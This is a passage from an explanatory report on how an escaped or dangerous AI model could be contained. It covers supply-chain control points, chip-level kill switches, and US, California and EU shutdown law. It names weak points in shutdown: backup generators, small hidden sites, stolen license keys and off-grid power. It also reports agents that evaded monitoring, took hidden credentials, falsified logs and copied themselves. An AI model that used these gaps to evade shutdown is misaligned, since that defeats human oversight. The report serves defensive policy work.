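Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the shutdown $50 billion. Officials should order the shutdown once they think the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. If backup services reduced the cost of the shutdown to $5 billion, they should order it above 0.5%. But a developer that would bear the whole $50 billion and only $100 billion of the catastrophe's cost would wait until the probability exceeded 50% if it considered only its own losses. This gap is a good reason not to leave the decision to the developer alone.

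The dependence argument applies wherever AI is widely deployed and lacks substitutes, even if the AIs have no unusual capabilities and do not coordinate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organization may keep the legal authority and physical access to intervene, yet find it increasingly difficult to do so because it has no workable alternative. They recommend independent fallback systems, staff who retain the skills to work without the AI, and tested procedures for switching over. These measures would lower S, but companies would have to keep paying for capacity and skills they seldom used. A fallback that ran on the same model would be useless if the model were the danger.

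### Stopping a component and stopping a process

Even a prompt and complete shutdown may not stop all the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component, such as a model or data center, and stopping the process it is part of. They accept that an off switch works well for a model on known hardware. But other systems or people may already have acted on the model's outputs, or several components may be causing harm together. In a fragile enough system, one action could start failures that continue without any AI running.

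Lee's exceptions concern harms that continue without the AI. If an AI helped someone release a dangerous virus, the virus would keep spreading after every copy of the AI had stopped. The malicious packages on RubyGems are a milder case of the same problem. By contrast, shutdown would be highly effective against an AI that had to keep giving instructions to cause harm, such as one operating drones remotely.

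This objection requires the weakest assumptions about AI of any considered here. The systems need not be highly capable or share a plan, because many copies with the same flaw can make the same error at once, and ordinary links between businesses can spread the consequences. The objection also weakens the case for containment the least, because stopping the source usually prevents further harm. It does mean that a shutdown plan should cover everything the system has set in motion.

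Sienicki and Sienicki observe that spare capacity can keep essential services running during a shutdown, but extra copies of the dangerous process make it harder to stop. Planners therefore need to know exactly which services should survive. They can act before they fully understand a failure, since automatic limits can respond to warning signs.

### The factual questions behind the dispute

Several of these disagreements depend on facts that people could investigate, such as how many people AI systems need. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes, because once only thousands or hundreds are necessary, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep the systems running. Lee expects the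 number to stay large for much longer than Cotra does.

Having many human operators does not by itself make AI easy to stop. Power grid workers often cannot stop supplying an AI system without also cutting off hospitals and homes. Technicians inside a data center can act more selectively, but there are fewer of them to persuade or replace. It therefore matters which workers can disconnect an AI system without cutting off everyone else, and whether they would still be employed after further automation.

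How much hardware a dangerous system needs is just as important. If it needs 100,000 chips, defenders have few places to search and few owners to persuade, but if it needs only a handful, the allies Karnofsky describes could host it almost anywhere. It also matters whether different AI systems would help or expose one another, since his most alarming scenario depends on them helping.

Yudkowsky and Soares would be less worried if models reliably revealed dangerous tendencies while still too weak to escape, and if developers then stopped those models. Tests can provide some evidence about the models, but a model that recognized a test could behave well until it was over. The behavior of developers and governments is easier to study, because they have already faced outages, recalls and crisis exercises in which stopping a system was expensive. Experiments could also test whether ordinary people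 would help an AI system stay running.

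## What running a frontier model requires, and who controls each part

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To run one, a company needs chips, a building, electricity, cooling, a network connection and staff. Several companies usually control these parts, and the model's developer may own none of them. The table shows the usual arrangement, from the chip factories to the people on site. The times are approximate, and those for power, cooling and staff reflect ordinary data-center practice.

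| Part | Who controls it | The developer's position | Effect of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and their machines | A few manufacturers and their governments | Buys or rents the chips they make | Running models continue; growth slows over months or years |
| Chips | Whoever bought them | Google and Meta own many; OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent | Stops the model in seconds if the owner switches them off |
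| Building | A cloud company, a landlord or the developer | Often rents | Stops the model in minutes or hours, once someone with access acts |
| Grid connection | The utility and the site operator | Often pays through the site's owner | Stops it in seconds without backup, or up to days with it |
| On-site generation | The plant's operator and its fuel supplier | Seldom owns it at a rented site | Stops it in seconds at the switch, or later if only the fuel stops |
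| Backup power | The site operator | Rents it with the building | Matters only if the main supply is off; fuel lasts about 12–48 hours |
| Cooling | The site operator | Rents it with the building | Stops the model in minutes |
| Network | The site operator and telecom carriers | Rents it | Isolates the model in seconds, but it keeps running |
| Staff | The cloud company, landlord and contractors | Employs few of them at a rented site | Takes months or years if staff only stop making repairs |

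### Chip factories and chips

Chip production is the most concentrated part of the supply chain, but restricting it is also the slowest way to exert control. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that three manufacturers dominated advanced processors in 2023: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Fewer than two dozen factories made chips of the sub-14-nanometer generations at the time. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, has no factories and relies mainly on TSMC.

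Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological obstacle to closing a chip factory. Rival governments could verify the closure with satellite images and electricity readings. They think a worldwide halt to chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades if it began early enough, but a halt would not stop a model already running. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that chip companies had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

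The machines that make chips also need regular servicing, which gives their makers some influence after a sale. The Match Act, a bill before the US Congress, originally would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the version negotiators approved in early December 2026 would instead require the companies to get US permission. If the US refused permission, a factory's output would fall gradually.

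Such pressure also encourages other countries to make their own chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who opposes new export controls points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He compares the controls with a 1998 US law that restricted satellite exports and led foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. Chip counts don't measure computing power, and Huawei's growth could have other causes. But American companies could not withhold those chips in an emergency.

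### Buildings and their owners

The largest AI sites are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks first, as of November 2026, the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic and which had about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. They exclude cooling, which adds roughly a fifth at sites run by the big cloud companies.

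Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Builders can turn empty land into a working data center in under two years, so a list of sites to switch off soon goes out of date.

The company that owns a data center is often not the company whose model runs there. SpaceXAI, for example, owns Colossus 1, but its competitor Anthropic uses it. Galileo Research (2026), an unsigned report and therefore weak evidence, states that OpenAI and Anthropic own none of the data centers they use, while Microsoft, Amazon and Google own many and rent much of the capacity to others. Ownership may become less clear-cut as OpenAI expands. Quartz (2026) describes OpenAI's Stargate program as a joint venture with the software company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. A colocation building may involve a landlord, a company that owns the machines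 and a developer that rents them.

Renting helps physical containment because a second company can stop the model. Ansari rates a cloud provider's ability to suspend accounts or limit access to chips as already deployable, and providers use it routinely. This is much more selective than cutting the power, since other customers' work can continue. When Google runs its own model in its own building, no outside company has equivalent control.

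A cloud provider may not notice that a customer's model is dangerous, because it usually can't see what the model is doing. It also has a reason not to suspend the customer, since it earns money from them. A suspended customer can try another provider or country, and an AI system using several accounts under different names might lose only one of them.

### Electricity

A utility can disconnect a site in seconds by opening a circuit breaker, but many data centers would keep running. Batteries power the machines for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Operators commonly store enough fuel for 12 to 48 hours and have contracts for more. Unless someone inside also disables the generators, cutting the power from outside could take two days to stop the model, longer than either of the hypothetical escapes described earlier would take.

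Very large AI sites are less able to wait out a power cutoff. With cooling, New Carlisle would draw about 1,240 MW at full capacity, or 30 million kilowatt-hours a day. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so running the whole site would take nearly 8 million liters a day, more than 200 tanker loads. The police could easily block deliveries on that scale. But an operator could save fuel by running only some of the machines, and an AI system trying to survive would need only a few. Some AI sites have little backup power. Microsoft has said its Fairwater site in Atlanta has no on-site generators or battery backup for its AI chips because the local grid is so reliable.

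On-site generation weakens the utility's control much more than backup diesel generators do. SpaceXAI, for example, installed gas turbines to supply its Colossus sites around Memphis. If a site has enough turbines, disconnecting it from the grid may have no effect, and only the plant's operators and the pipeline company can stop the power. They are still few and easy to identify, but whether an official could lawfully order them to cut the power is a separate question.

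### Cooling and network links

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. If the cooling pumps or fans stop, the chips reach their temperature limit within minutes and slow down or shut down. The site operator can therefore stop a model by turning off the cooling, though this could damage the equipment. Cutting off the town water supply usually takes longer, because many sites recirculate their water or store some in tanks.

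Disconnecting the network takes seconds, and both the operator and the telecom carriers can do it. The model keeps running, but it can no longer send out its weights, receive instructions or control machines elsewhere. For a suspected escape, this is often a better first step than cutting the power, because it causes less damage if the alarm is false, preserves evidence in the machines' memory and gives managers more time to decide. But it cannot bring back a copy that has already left.

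### Staff and repairs

A large data center usually has between a few dozen and a few hundred permanent staff, including technicians, electricians and guards. Contractors and equipment makers do some of the repairs. Only a few of these people need to cooperate to switch the machines off. Refusing to repair the hardware would stop an AI system much more slowly, even though hardware in large clusters fails constantly.

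Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and hardware failures caused 78% of them. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail about every 30 minutes. Meta's interruption rate, scaled to that size, gives about the same figure. The paper also reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 newer chips.

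Engineers have reduced the interruption rate somewhat. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a later training job on about 32,000 chips averaged 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Meta's earlier run works out to 3.8, at eight chips per server.

Most of these interruptions would not disable a site, even if nobody repaired it. During training, thousands of chips must work in step, so one fault can halt them all, but software can often restart the job from a saved state without the faulty machine. Despite the interruptions, Meta trained for more than 90% of the available time. ByteRobust, a recovery system from the Chinese company ByteDance, kept a cluster of 9,600 chips productive for 97% of a three-month period that included more than 38,000 detected failures. When a model is being served rather than trained, its copies are more independent, so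 one can fail while the rest continue.

The number of machines that need a person to fix them is a better guide. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM's AI clusters, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. Suppose that this share of the machines broke permanently each month and nobody repaired them. After a year, the working share would be

0.98^12 = 78% at the lower rate, or 0.95^12 = 54% at the higher rate

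At the lower failure rate, half the machines would still work after about 34 months, and at the higher rate, after about 13 months. The actual time could be longer, since some failures need only a restart, or much shorter, since a single broken pump or power unit can stop many machines at once. But a site could plausibly run for months without repairs, so in an emergency the staff's ability to disconnect it matters more than their ability to strike.

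### The hardware needed to serve one copy

The model in the earlier escape example had 2 terabytes of weights. Running it at a useful speed requires keeping the weights in the chips' memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 2,000 / 80 = 25 chips. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, so a practical minimum is 32 chips, or four ordinary servers.

A small site in Atlanta that SpaceXAI uses draws 17.3 MW at its peak, according to Epoch AI data republished by Globaia. Its computing capacity equals 11,470 H100s, which works out to about 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per H100. At that rate, the 32 H100s for one copy of the model would need 32 × 1.5 = 48 kW, about as much as one public fast charger for electric cars.

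| | H100s or equivalent | Power | Copies it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the model | 32 | 48 kW | 1 |
| SpaceXAI's Atlanta site | 11,470 | 17.3 MW | about 360 |
| New Carlisle | about 690,000 | 1,037 MW | about 21,600 |

The New Carlisle row is only a rough comparison, because it applies Atlanta's power per chip to a site that uses Amazon's own chips. It still shows the difference in scale between training a frontier model, which takes a site visible in satellite images, and hosting a single copy, which takes part of a room. Compressing the weights to half their size would roughly halve the number of chips again, with some loss of quality. Serving millions of customers does take large sites, because each copy can answer only a limited number of people at once, but an escaped model would not have to serve them.

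Even experts who search for data centers miss the small ones. Epoch AI generally tracks sites that will reach 100 MW or more and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. A site just under 100 MW could hold about 2,000 copies of the example model. Epoch AI estimates that its data covered only 26% of the world's AI computing power in March 2026. Owners and utilities know about their own sites, so the rest isn't necessarily secret, but nobody has published a complete map that officials could use in an emergency.

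Electricity readings and infrared images can help find large sites, but a site drawing 48 kW would be hard to notice. Ansari notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of searching for hidden buildings. It warns that inspectors may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips, because several such sites could train a large model together. Tracking would have to improve a great deal for this to work. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were all comparable to H100s, they could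 run about 14,000 copies of the example model.

### Controls built into the chips

Nitzberg is one of several researchers who want to build the controls into the chips. A 2024 paper by researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI, suggested that regulators could disable chips remotely. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* objected that such a switch would attract hackers and governments that wanted to stop projects they disliked.

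The simplest design would send the chip a signal to stop, but its owner could block the signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore argues that the only reliable remote off switch is an operating license that expires. The chip works only while it has a valid license, which an authority signs with a secret cryptographic key. The authority stops the chip by not renewing the license. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each check the license and disable part of the chip if the license runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. In another design, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal speed.

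The length of the license determines how fast the switch works. If licenses last 30 days and the authority stops renewing them at a random moment, a chip runs for another 15 days on average, which is far too long to stop an escape. If chips need a message every minute, as Nitzberg suggests, the delay is at most a minute, but an ordinary network fault could stop every chip that depends on the service. The signing key also becomes a valuable target. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies forged licenses as a major risk, and an AI system that stole the key could renew its own licenses.

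None of this was ready in 2026. In April, Ansari rated off switches built into chips as still needing research and development. He cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms and another 4 years for enough new chips to come into use. If work had started that month, the switches would have been widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in 2024, when they thought engineers could design one secure add-on processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but Ansari still put that technology in the research stage. Scribner reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed operating licenses in 2024, also thinks existing versions need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them.

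Location checks are closer to deployment. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must be within 1,500 kilometers, because the signal has to travel both ways. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. Replies to several servers narrow the area. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to answer from elsewhere.

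Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of location check. One of them told Tavenner that only physical inspections and these timed messages were secure and accurate enough, and that the messages were more cost-effective. An argument against tracking published in Tech Policy Press, which is also relevant to containment, is that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would help officials find a suspected machine, but they would first need a reason to suspect it.

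In early December 2026, congressional leaders approved adding the Chip Security Act to the annual US defense bill, which had not yet passed. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips that companies send abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that gave the department up to a year after enactment and accepted periodic audits instead of technical tracking. Rehman, who has no legal training, reasonably objects that operators could move chips before a predictable inspection.

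The chip industry's main association called the tracking requirement "potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could meet the requirement, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But on 30 November, the company announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the software's coverage at more than 100,000 chips, which may be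 fewer than smugglers moved in two years. Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

Fleet Intelligence could help find a machine but could not stop it. Nvidia says the software only reads data and that its chips contain no kill switches. Anyone who wanted to disable a chip remotely in 2026 therefore had to go through the company operating it. Ansari expects many governments to reject chips that a foreign authority could turn off. Some proposals would require several countries to agree before a shutdown, which would slow the decision.

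### Where physical control ends

Physical control is weakest for open-weight models, since their developers cannot switch off other people's copies. A government could order websites to remove the weights, but that would only prevent some new downloads. Barnett and colleagues think controlling a dangerous model after its weights are released might require monitoring ordinary consumer computers, and they rate the technology for such monitoring as far from ready. If an open model is small enough to fit on one gaming computer, no realistic search could track down its copies.

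Stolen weights create the same problem without the developer's consent. Laboratory tests suggest that some AI models can copy weights to other machines and start them there when security is weak and hardware is available. The number of suitable machines limits how far a large model can spread this way, because most home computers have far less memory than 32 H100s. The model would most likely run in data centers, whose owners could still stop it if they found out.

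A government may easily detect a data center abroad but be unable to shut it down without another government's help. An American cloud company can remotely disconnect its own servers in Malaysia, but not a Chinese company's servers running Huawei chips. US export rules can restrict access to American chips overseas. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 that requires licenses for some data centers serving Chinese companies. Such a rule can deter operators in advance but doesn't shut down their machines.

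A utility cannot cut off a site that generates all its own power off the grid. If the site uses gas turbines, it still needs a steady supply of fuel, which someone can block. A site that runs on solar panels and batteries needs no fuel deliveries, so stopping it requires access to the site or its network. A small solar farm could power the 48 kW example if it had enough panels to also charge the batteries for the night. A gigawatt site would need far more land and equipment and would be hard to hide.

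Several companies also plan solar-powered data centers in orbit. Google has announced a two-satellite test for early 2027. Nobody could unplug such a data center by hand. Its operator could send a command to switch it off, but if the AI system had taken over the satellite's controls, people on the ground might only be able to refuse it radio contact. The satellites would be easy to track. With no technicians to repair them, half their machines would stop working within about one to three years at IBM's failure rates, unless the operator launched replacements.

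## Who has the legal power to order a shutdown

A company can usually switch off its own machines without anyone's permission. Officials need legal power to force a shutdown when the company refuses, cannot act or doesn't know that anything is wrong. An October 2026 white paper that Colgan and colleagues wrote for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab found that US officials could not quickly cut the power within the law. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), the rules for the power grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a program in one building endangering people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the system could have copied itself elsewhere.

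### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last of six steps, because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer or the company deploying the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the network or revoke credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
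| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the colocation operator | Officials have to reach many companies and may miss a connection; their legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both |
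| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

In tests, AI agents have shown signs of evading monitoring, and some have obtained credentials their operators didn't know about. The white paper gives four reasons why the steps before grid disconnection might all fail. The developer may be unwilling to act or unable to. The system may have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree soon enough that they have lost control.

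These four problems are linked when the system is hostile, because it could deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown and falsify the data they rely on. Colgan and colleagues therefore expect such a system to try to cause all four at once. The chance of all four coinciding could then be higher than the 1 in 10,000 that would apply if each had an independent 10% chance of occurring.

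The main example is less extreme than a threat to civilization, which might lead officials to disregard the legal obstacles. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a colocation data center. The license gives the model's developer no control over the resulting agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of the credentials to revoke. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm falsified logs that show nothing wrong.

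This case is favorable for physical containment in one respect, because the agent runs on identifiable hardware that the colocation operator could switch off. Most of the delay comes from discovering the problem and persuading the operator or a judge to act. Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut would probably fail if the agent moved to other machines first.

Even a prompt order to cut the power could fail. The white paper's five failure modes include difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions that would apply it. In two recent events, data centers lost their grid connection but kept running on backup power. Grid disconnection adds little at a site with good backup, because an operator willing to disable the backup could switch off the machines instead, and a court or the police would have to overrule an operator who refused.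 Colgan and colleagues call grid disconnection a weak backstop at best and consider the courts the realistic route when companies won't act voluntarily.

### Finding the right switch and its owner

Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort kill switches by intervention level, meaning where they act, from chips and buildings to software and communications. Each level has its own intervention owners, who can take narrow or broad actions. On the network, for example, an owner could block one address or cut the connections between many.

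The right action depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider can block the criminal's IP address or account. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, several owners may have to coordinate a broader shutdown. Before ordering a shutdown, officials need to know where the incident originates, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who can take that action and how to contact them.

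CSET compares AI kill switches with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in dangerous conditions. The comparison is helpful for machines inside one data center but less so for an escaped agent. A refinery's owner controls the whole plant and can install the shutdown system in advance, while an escaped agent may be using machines owned by companies with no connection to its developer. An official with clear legal authority could still spend hours finding the right company.

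### What existing US law allows

The Energy Department's main emergency power is designed to keep electricity flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity. The emergencies it covers include shortages, sudden increases in demand and "other causes", so a lawyer could argue that an escaped AI system qualifies. But the section does not expressly authorize the secretary to cut off an individual customer.

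*US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that in July the department told East Coast data centers to use their generators so that residents had more power for air conditioning. This shows that officials can ask data centers at short notice to stop drawing on the grid. It is poor evidence that they could stop an AI system, since the generators were meant to keep the computers running.

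Under another section of the same act, the president can declare a grid security emergency, for instance during a cyberattack that threatens the grid's reliability. The energy secretary can then order emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time. This power might apply if an AI system attacked the grid, but it would be much harder to use if it attacked banks or hospitals.

Texas has gone furthest in requiring a physical switch. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires customers that need at least 75 megawatts (MW) and connect to the Texas grid after 2025 to have equipment that lets their supply be cut when the grid operator orders blackouts to prevent a wider failure. When a shortage is imminent, the operator can also tell some of them to reduce their demand or use their backup generators. The equipment could disconnect a large AI site quickly, but the law authorizes its use for electricity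 shortages, not dangerous software. The threshold is also more than 1,500 times the 48 kilowatts needed for the single copy in the earlier example.

For network connections, the Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Congress wrote this power for telephones and telegraphs, and its application to the internet is uncertain. Using it to stop one AI system would also be drastic, because a data center's carriers serve other customers.

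A court order can be more selective. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts up to 14 days, without first hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The government would still need a legal claim, evidence and a person or company to receive the order. In the Brown example, investigators would have grounds to seek a warrant for the servers only after tracing the agent's break-ins to them.

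In 2021 a federal court in Texas let the FBI remove malicious code from hundreds of computers running Microsoft's email software without first asking their owners. This is a useful precedent for acting on many private machines at once. But the operation came about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the software's vulnerabilities, and the code did not act to evade removal.

Export controls restrict transfers of chips, software and technology to other countries, and some releases to foreign nationals inside the United States. They could force a developer to withhold a model from certain users. If the developer couldn't separate those users from the rest, it might have to suspend the model for everyone. But this is an indirect way to stop a model, and it works only if the developer can still control the model.

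### The bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in 2026 would require developers to build a kill switch, but they differ on who could order its use. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security.

| | What the AI Kill Switch Act would provide |
|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Those developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
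| Companies covered | Those that operate such a system, offer it to others and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Required abilities | Stop the model from running, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down |
| Who may give an order | The homeland security secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
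| Incidents that allow an order | Interference with a lawful shutdown; unintended behavior that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; concealment from monitoring or shutdown systems; or loss of control |
| Appeal | The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court; a request to the secretary does not suspend the order |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and $2 million a day for other violations |

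The secretary's order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would preserve the weights and activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance. Preserving the weights would help investigators, but someone would have to guard them afterward.

The bill defines loss of control broadly enough to include a model that gains unauthorized access to its own weights or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Officials could therefore act before anyone dies, but many ordinary software faults could also fit the definition.

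The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could be a serious gap. Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. The OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time. A court might decide that the exclusion ended when they left the controlled environment, but the bill contains no such limit. The sponsor's draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

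The bill could also fail in the Brown example. The firm running the agent would probably earn less than $500 million from it, so the secretary could not order the firm to act. The original developer might be large enough, but it has no control over the agent. The bill lets the department revise which companies and systems are covered, and a revision could bring in the firm. But the bill gives the secretary no express power over a data center operator that only rents out the machines.

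A covered company would have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. In the earlier escape example, the second copy started after 14.4 hours, so a company that used the full 15 days would leave officials no chance to prevent the escape.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. In August, Lieu called on Congress to pass it by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In mid-November, CSET still described kill-switch mandates as proposals. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

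The AI Emergency Button Act, from Republican Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to provide a shutdown switch, which the companies would operate rather than the government. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Republican Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected because it would cause further delay. The bill was not defeated and could still advance by the ordinary route.

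Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. This criticism is only partly fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires companies to maintain the means of shutdown and officials to check that a shutdown has happened. It applies more strongly to steps beyond the developer's control, because the bill provides no procedure for internet carriers or utilities.

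### California's vetoed bill and the new proposals

California nearly adopted a shutdown requirement two years earlier. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to promptly and fully shut down the copies they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. The same day, the Governor of California (2024) announced that he had signed a narrower law requiring the state's emergency office to expand its assessment of the threats AI poses to critical infrastructure.

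Newsom returned to the idea after the summer's incidents. His executive order of 18 September 2026 did not require anyone to install a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) points out. It gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists four subjects for them to consider:

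- placing independent auditors inside AI companies
- having such auditors verify the companies' safety reports
- creating a kill switch that the auditors would test continually
- adding loss of control to the incidents that companies must report

The governor soon named a panel of four experts. One of them, Jason Goldman, said that whether a model can be reliably shut down is among the hardest questions in AI governance (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

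The resulting report recommends a much stronger power than the order created. State officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift it once the danger passed and investigate afterward.

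CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would also have to show they could shut them down. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. This is a large improvement, but 48 hours would still be too long in the 14.4-hour example. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a further proposal to let the state cap the use of AI to design its successors.

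None of this was law in early December 2026, and California had no power to order such a shutdown. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom announced on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation. He wanted lawmakers, due back on 7 December, to pass it before he left office. The state would act when a developer "cannot or will not" contain an imminent danger. But if the developer cannot contain it, an order addressed only to the developer would achieve nothing. Officials would need authority over whoever controlled the hardware, and a company in another state might dispute California's right to give it orders.

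### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union's AI Act treats dangerous AI mainly as an unsafe product. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that refuse, by up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall of an AI system built on such a model can include disabling it for the businesses that use it, which is close to a shutdown.

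These powers are broader than anything in current US law, but they were not designed for an emergency lasting hours. National authorities that find a dangerous AI system may give a company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. The act generally excludes research and testing before a product goes on the market, so it may not cover an agent that escapes from a developer's internal test. It will also require high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to let the people overseeing them interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. That should help a business stop its own system, but not a copy that someone else is running.

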